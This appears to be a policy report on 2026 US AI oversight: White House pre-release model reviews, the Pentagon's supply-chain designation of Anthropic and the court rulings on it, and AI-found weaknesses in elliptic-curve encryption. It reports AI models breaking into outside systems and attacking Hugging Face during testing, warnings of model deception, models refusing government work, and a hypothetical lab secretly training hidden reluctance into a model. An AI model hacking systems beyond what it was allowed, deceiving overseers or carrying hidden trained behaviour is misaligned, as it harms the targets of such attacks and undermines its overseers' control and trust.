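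If officials publish a threshold, a developer could aim to score just below it. They could reduce that risk by naming broad kinds of ability and keeping the test questions secret. The case against automatic release is stronger, because an agency that found something alarming on day 29 might not be able to explain it to a court by day 31. But De Mooy's plan would let the government use an existing emergency power in that situation if it stated its reasons.

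### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) listed what the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has been testing American models.

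Conner set out the argument in detail in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under a licensing system, the government sets a standard and decides who may use a product early and when the company may sell it to everyone. He thinks the White House has taken on all these roles since April. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that the steps work together because other companies have watched the government switch off Anthropic's best products and will probably agree to a "voluntary" delay.

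People with very different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was already calling the order a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime in June. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result seemed likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies could not refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

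The public evidence in mid-October was thinner than this agreement suggests, consisting mainly of one compulsory shutdown and one twelve-day delay. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as keeping government customers. Companies can also gain from voluntary rules because these give power to both industry and the White House, according to an essay in Just Security. For example, a lab could reassure customers by telling them it had passed a government review.

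*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) strengthened Conner's case in December. It reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back "several models". VandeHei did not name them, so they might include Anthropic's two models and GPT-5.6, which the public already knew about. If officials have also rejected models the public has not heard of, Conner's description is right in practice, regardless of what section 3(c) prohibits.

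Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, and disputed reports that it had asked labs to pause some cryptographic work. Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* that the agency had warned that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies. The NSA could settle much of the disagreement, without helping attackers, by publishing how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many releases it delayed.

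Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily. But he objects to a president doing this alone and in secret. The White House could, for example, make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that it has done either, but under the current arrangement it would be hard to find out.

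### The summer's incidents and the calls to slow down

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into outside systems three times during tests. Gao adds that in the same period the AI Security Institute warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models.

These incidents exposed a weakness in the June order. The government reviews a model before its developer shares it with partners, but these models did harm while their developers were still testing them. A lab could comply fully with the order and still run a dangerous model internally for months. The NSA may look at some models earlier, depending on what is in the framework, but the order doesn't require labs to allow this.

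In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, lab employees asked the government to back work on tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask for an immediate halt. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, and chatbot subscribers promptly sued the executives' companies, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors.

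Competing companies rarely ask for a limit on their own main product, but these companies may face the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between countries. They can't easily enforce a joint slowdown themselves, and the lawsuit shows one reason why, but a government can require all of them to slow down at once.

### A "morally binding" accord and a new task force

Trump invited the companies' leaders to the White House at the end of September. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised to:

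- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend;
- give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems;
- arrange outside evaluations;
- have an independent committee of the board review reports on these controls.

The accord had no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball doesn't mention any commitment to slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the accord as a first step.

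The same week, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to company emails, executives had asked for faster testing, and the testing did not include adequate security checks. If this is right, OpenAI employees saw the problem but lacked the authority to stop the work. The accord's second promise addresses this, but if a company breaks that promise, its employees can still only complain to the same executives or go to the press.

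Courts may do more to enforce good behaviour. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the company is liable even though its models acted on their own. A ruling against OpenAI would give every lab a financial reason to contain its models, but the case could take years.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, using his preferred name for AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), the other members include:

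- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal hiring.

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. The Associated Press mentions no deadline for the group's work.

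The task force partly settled who was in charge of AI oversight. In August, Gao had reported that the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were running it together, with no single official responsible. VandeHei thinks Trump almost certainly chose Clayton partly because he oversees the NSA, which VandeHei considers the only agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. IFP had wanted the Commerce Department to lead, with CAISI doing the testing. Within days of the June order, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

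The NSA has the experts, which is a good argument for using it. But it also wants to use new hacking abilities against other countries, and a flaw that a model finds is useful for spying only until someone fixes it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune (2026) that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Congress made a similar choice in 1946, when it took control of atomic energy away from the Army.

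### The leaked bill, the elections and Amodei's plan

Since June, Anthropic had publicly argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

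Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. To block a model, an agency would have to prove that a catastrophe was close. That would be hard, because the main difficulty with new models is that nobody knows everything they can do. A directive like the one Anthropic received in June, which gave no details of the danger, would almost certainly have failed to meet this standard.

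Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well, and Transformer judged that strong legislation had become much more likely.

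The elections will probably affect secrecy before they affect the law. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask how it assessed models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Senators in the minority can't compel answers, but a committee majority can issue subpoenas and question the NSA behind closed doors. New legislation would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and he opposes a federal AI law. A law that passed anyway and took effect eighteen months after January 2027 would start in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human researchers.

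Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out a more demanding plan than the leaked bill. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would apply inside the lab, where the June order has least effect. It would slow research by less than its length suggests, because the lab could go on using its older model in the meantime. Suppose that research runs at speed *r* with the old model and at speed *s* with the new one. A wait of *W* days then sets the lab back by

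*W*(1 − *r*/*s*).

A 90-day wait sets progress back by only 18 days if the new model would raise the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the normal rate, but by 45 days if it would raise it from 2 to 4 times. The rule therefore usefully delays the largest leaps the most. It also gives testers two or three times as long as the June order does. Its weak point is the phrase "much stronger", since a lab could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

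David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Anthropic could afford permanent evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up could. But the plan is for frontier labs, and the lab with the biggest advance would lose the most by waiting. Sacks's charge better fits the leaked bill, which would have made it hard for the government to block Anthropic's models. It also fits the administration's framework, which a few large companies commented on in draft and their smaller competitors have never seen.

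### Quick, executive, secret and voluntary

| Date in 2026 | Step | What obliged the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order on reviews before release | Nothing |
| 12 June | Suspension of two Anthropic models | Export-control law |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A government request |
| 3 August | Review framework finished | Nothing |
| Late September | Accord with six companies | A promise |
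| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Nothing |

The administration can defend most of this record. Congress had not passed a law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in the autumn that technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. The White House can revise a voluntary framework whenever models change. Its two known interventions were short, and the companies kept talking to it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order created a government test for dangerous capability, which any later compulsory system would need. VandeHei, who did more than anyone to expose the NSA's role, calls the approach "smart, proactive thinking".

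Speed is the strongest part of this defence, though the government acted faster on some things than others. It restricted Fable 5 within days of its launch, using an existing law. It finished the review framework 118 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete more than doubles in that time, but Congress would have taken much longer.

Relying on requests is harder to defend. In practice, it favours companies on good terms with the White House, and a company the president dislikes has reason to fear the next directive. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. The uncertainty also affects customers, because a hospital or bank that builds its systems on a frontier model can lose the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

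Secrecy is the least justified of the four features. The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, because they could reveal the attacks it knows how to carry out or detect. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the time limit or the way to appeal. Keeping these secret makes the reviews less useful even for security, because developers can't prepare for rules they don't know, and outside experts can't point out mistakes.

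By December the government had much more control over when Americans could use a new model than in April. It had gained far less control over what labs did with their models before release, and none of its measures made it easier for developers to correct or stop their own AI systems. The accord's promises on monitoring might eventually help developers do so, if the companies keep them.

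## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the White House was deciding when companies could release new models, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use a model it already had. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In February 2026 the government ordered all these agencies to stop because Anthropic would not drop two limits in its terms of use.

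### Two limits

From 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack a target by itself. Officials did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. They gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

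That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he objected to the word "lawful". AI can do things with data about Americans that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law might rule out very little.

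On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's limits on use. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

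Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From a contract to a blacklist

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

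Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, set out the justification afterwards in a four-page memo on 2 March, calling Anthropic hostile and warning that it might disable or alter Claude during a war. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian departments, including State, the Treasury and Veterans Affairs, stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

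### The replacements

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI had apparently obtained some kind of safeguard, since Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Because of Hegseth's January order, OpenAI and xAI presumably also accepted "any lawful use". Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

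The Pentagon took longer than planned to stop using Claude. Its instructions of 5 March gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On that schedule, the move would take seven months. At the current rate, the length of tasks that AI can do nearly quadruples in that time, so a ministry that has to replace its only supplier could fall well behind before it finishes.

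Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute's merits. He also said that military users preferred new versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's platform, such as a ban on building agents, more than the models on it.

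### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Congress passed the older law, now section 3252 of title 10, over fears of foreign sabotage. It passed the newer one, section 4713 of title 41, in 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
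| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Officials had accepted the same limits for two years, and the record did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited its statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. Lin also found that an open disagreement about contract terms was not the covert sabotage Congress had in mind, and that there was no sign Hegseth had considered milder measures. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban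 on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The ruling changed little at the Pentagon, because the designation under section 4713 was still in force. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Michael said publicly a week after the ruling that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

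The D.C. Circuit then upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about notice under section 3252. She relied partly on earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, including one about Hesai, a Chinese company, and saw no emergency that justified acting before giving notice.

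The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, since "any person" covers a friendly American supplier much more easily than "an adversary" does. It doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about the motive. The timing supports Katsas more than Lin allowed. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract two days before Amodei's public refusal, so he might well have carried it out if Amodei had refused in private. But Lin's explanation fits the wider measures better, because a contract dispute can't explain why the housing finance agency had to give up Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying it for unrelated work.

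### Whether a developer's influence is a security risk

Katsas's argument about the technology could matter to every lab. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. So the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would perform as needed, and the majority held that this uncertainty was a national security risk covered by the law.

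Lin had described similar incidents very differently. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but the company took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

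She also found that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model on the Pentagon's systems. The company had no technical way to enforce the two disputed limits, which existed only in the contract. By the summer the government had largely abandoned its claim about a back door, but it still feared that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model before delivering it.

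That fear has some basis, because a military that depends on a model also depends on the people who trained it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new model, but testing can't rule out every hidden behaviour.

But this is equally true of OpenAI, xAI and Google. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Using several suppliers reduces the harm any one could do, but the Pentagon still can't see what each has trained into its model. A developer's influence over its model also allows it to correct dangerous behaviour. If courts treat that influence as a threat in itself, the government could gain institutional control over a lab by penalising the work that lets the lab control its AI.

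Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. One argument for a narrower definition is that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret such general words in light of the preceding examples. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

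On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree. The full court had overturned panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. These cases show that the judges are willing to overturn such rulings, but not how often they decline to.

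### A risk and a partner at once

On 2 March Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. On 7 April he warned bank chiefs about Mythos, and on 17 April he and Amodei discussed cooperation. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos.

A court ruling explains part of the contradiction. In March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to civilian agencies, so they could deal with Anthropic again while the Pentagon continued to exclude it. But the ruling doesn't explain why the NSA was using Mythos, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

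Officials could sensibly want Claude for one purpose and not another. If a model refuses to check code, an engineer can try a different one, but a refusal during a missile attack could get people killed. This defends the Pentagon's position if it was worried about refusals, but not if it was worried about sabotage, as Michael claimed in his memo, because a saboteur's model would be especially dangerous when used by an agency to look for security flaws in classified networks. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it wanted such help from a company it called an intolerable risk.

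Different parts of the government were probably making separate decisions about Anthropic. Hegseth wanted to establish that suppliers do not set conditions for the military, while Bessent and the NSA wanted the best available tool for an urgent problem. A leap in capability made the company more useful to the government within weeks of the ban, but the Pentagon did not withdraw the designation.

### Who should set the limits

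The government's best argument is a democratic one, that voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict what the military does, but neither can remove Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be certain what they are allowed to do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If that account is right, the arrangement was unworkable in a war, however good the company's intentions.

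This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, and nobody in the case denied that the Pentagon could do that. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The disagreement is over whether the government can also punish a supplier for the terms it offers. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If its estimate of the damage was right, the full penalty would have cost it at least twenty times as much as losing that agreement.

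The penalty also affects companies outside the dispute. The technology industry group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), complains that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Lawyers have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

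The dispute could lead labs to stop setting limits on military use or, less obviously, to keep those limits secret. Anthropic put its two limits in a contract, where officials could read them and walk away. A lab that shared its concerns but feared the same treatment might accept "any lawful use" and quietly train its model to be reluctant to help with uses the lab opposed. That would be much closer to the hidden interference the government says it fears, and the Pentagon would be less likely to discover it before a crisis.

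Anthropic's refusal also had little effect on what the military can do, because other labs were ready to supply it. A company that accepts some losses can keep its own model out of a use it considers dangerous, but it can't keep other labs' models out. The two limits would bind the Pentagon only if every frontier lab insisted on them or Congress wrote them into law. A law would also answer the democratic objection, because elected officials would then set the limits.

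## The encryption discoveries of 2026

While the Pentagon was moving its classified work off Claude, Anthropic was in private talks with the NSA, which is part of the same department. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The public heard nothing until 2 December 2026, when the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption sooner.

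### What public-key encryption protects

Two people who share a secret key can scramble their messages so that nobody else can read them. But a bank and a new customer have never met to agree on a key. Public-key encryption solves this by giving each side a pair of keys, one that anyone may see and one that stays private. Strangers can then agree on a secret over a line that others may be tapping. The owner of a private key can also sign a file, and anyone can check the signature. Browsers use both when they connect to a bank. Phones check signatures before installing updates, and bitcoin owners sign their payments.

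The two common systems each depend on a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. RSA, which dates from 1977, uses multiplication. A computer can instantly multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a rule for "adding" points on a curve. A computer can quickly add a starting point to itself an enormous number of times, but someone who sees only the first and last points can't feasibly work out that number, which is the private key. Elliptic curves give the same protection as RSA with much smaller keys, so modern browsers and phones use them by default (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*).

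Nobody has proved that either calculation must be hard to reverse. People trust both systems mainly because mathematicians have tried to break them for decades and failed. That record is less reassuring now that AI is solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for just as long.

Replacements already existed because cryptographers had been preparing for a different threat, quantum computers, which use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could defeat both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one that large, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later if one is built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for new systems in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. These "post-quantum" systems run on ordinary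 computers and use different mathematics.

### From private talks to a public warning

The talks with the NSA and CAISI began in the summer. The labs had not broken any encryption in use, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

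A later finding, a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography, was apparently the most important. *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic found the flaw in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). The flaw affects one version of the system, and exploiting it would not take a quantum computer, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). The *Times* relied on unnamed sources, and neither lab has said which systems are affected.

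On 2 December the NSA announced that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) The agency said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It told operators to list every place where they use vulnerable encryption, plan replacements and buy equipment that can accept new algorithms later.

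The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement the same day that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both can be true, since a serious threat may still be years away or limited to a few systems. But an engineer who read only one could easily have concluded either that the problem was an emergency or that it could wait.

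Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the guidance late that night. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," wrote Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. When people asked which systems to worry about, he named RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

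### How serious the weakness is

A weakness in an encryption system can be far too small to let anyone break it. For a common 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the best published method on an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take roughly ten trillion years. With a method a million times faster, it would still take ten million years, but with one a billion billion times faster, it would take less than six minutes. The public doesn't know where the discovery falls between these extremes.

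Outside experts mostly assume that the discoveries are relatively harmless for now. Geller found that they agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). Johnson read the labs' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was coming (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, 2026). Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, was nevertheless surprised that the NSA had issued a warning, and called such warnings "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

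These experts had not seen the findings either, but the British government apparently had more information. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use but posed "no immediate threat", as Martin (2026) reported in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*.

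The defensive measures are more informative than the statements. On 3 December Google said that from March its Chrome browser would reject websites whose certificates come from an authority that signs with P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. A certificate is a signed file that proves a website is genuine. Google gave no reason for singling out P-256. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that the authorities can switch to P-384, a larger curve, or to RSA. A quantum computer would defeat both of those too, so the change makes little sense as protection against quantum computers. The NSA's guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to the new standards.

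The most likely explanation is that the weakness reduces the safety margin of smaller keys but leaves larger ones with plenty to spare. Even with a method a billion billion times faster, the same machine would need about 200 trillion years to break a 384-bit curve, provided the speed-up was no greater for larger keys. This explanation is inferred from public precautions, and Google may simply have wanted to retire an old curve. That outsiders can draw such inferences shows how hard it is to keep a weakness secret once defenders start to act on it. Flerov guessed at the atomic bomb in a similar way in 1942, after noticing that articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

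The market reaction was hard to interpret. A flaw in elliptic curves would clearly threaten bitcoin, because a thief who could work out private keys could spend other people's coins. According to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin's price rose about 3% on 5 December, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders may have felt relieved at first and then noticed that the labs had not said whether bitcoin's mathematics was safe, though a 3% move on a weekend might mean nothing.

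### The request to pause

The pause is the closest the US government is known to have come to asking labs to stop a line of AI research because it was going too well. It had no public legal basis, and no outsider could check whether the labs complied. The request itself is in dispute. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA says it isn't slowing AI, but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, so it may have come from another office.

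The date of the request is not public either. If officials asked before October, they failed to prevent the discovery that worried them most. If they asked later, they had let the work continue for months after the first warnings. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a different kind of encryption, so either the request did not cover all cryptography or Anthropic did not fully comply.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended continuing such research in their joint statement, arguing that encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The reported sequence of events supports her argument. If a second American lab could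 repeat most of the result within about a month, a capable foreign lab could probably find it too, even if it took longer.

The case for a pause is that nobody can steal an unfinished method. A working method for breaking elliptic curves would be a prime target for foreign spies, who could use it without repeating the research. More research on breaking RSA and elliptic curves would also do little for defenders, who already know they must replace both. The labs' argument is much stronger for the new standards, because a flaw in those would mean everyone was moving to the wrong replacement. A sensible pause would therefore cover practical attacks on RSA and elliptic curves but leave researchers free to test the new standards. There is no sign that officials drew this distinction.

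Both labs say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These steps should give the labs more technical control over their models, but the government gained little institutional control. Although the NSA can examine unreleased models itself, officials heard of this progress from the labs, and the administration asked for a pause instead of ordering one.

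### What secrecy gained and cost

Keeping the flaw secret for months gave officials time to prepare guidance and brief large technology companies, so defenders had instructions on the day they learned of the danger. An earlier, vaguer announcement might have caused panic or prompted foreign intelligence services to look for the flaw.

The elliptic curve discovery stayed secret for one or two months, if the *Times* has the dates right. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly wait longer, giving its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. But a software flaw usually has one maker who can repair it. RSA and elliptic curves are built into products from thousands of companies, so most of the people who have to act could not start until the public warning.

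The delay could be expensive for anyone who bought long-lived equipment during those months. Many devices check a signature on their basic software each time they start, and some can never change the algorithm they use to check it. The NSA warned that anyone who bought such devices without quantum-resistant protection might have to replace the hardware later. A utility that ordered equipment in September had NIST's standards and years of general advice, but did not know that the danger had become more urgent.

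Access to the secret was also uneven, as it had been with Mythos. A few large companies received private briefings, but their smaller competitors and customers did not. The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult. Publishing the method would be a poor remedy while so many systems remain exposed. The labs could instead let a few independent cryptographers examine the results in confidence and publish an assessment of how serious the results are. Anthropic did something similar with its November papers, which it showed to a panel of outside cryptographers before releasing them.

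### Migration against discovery

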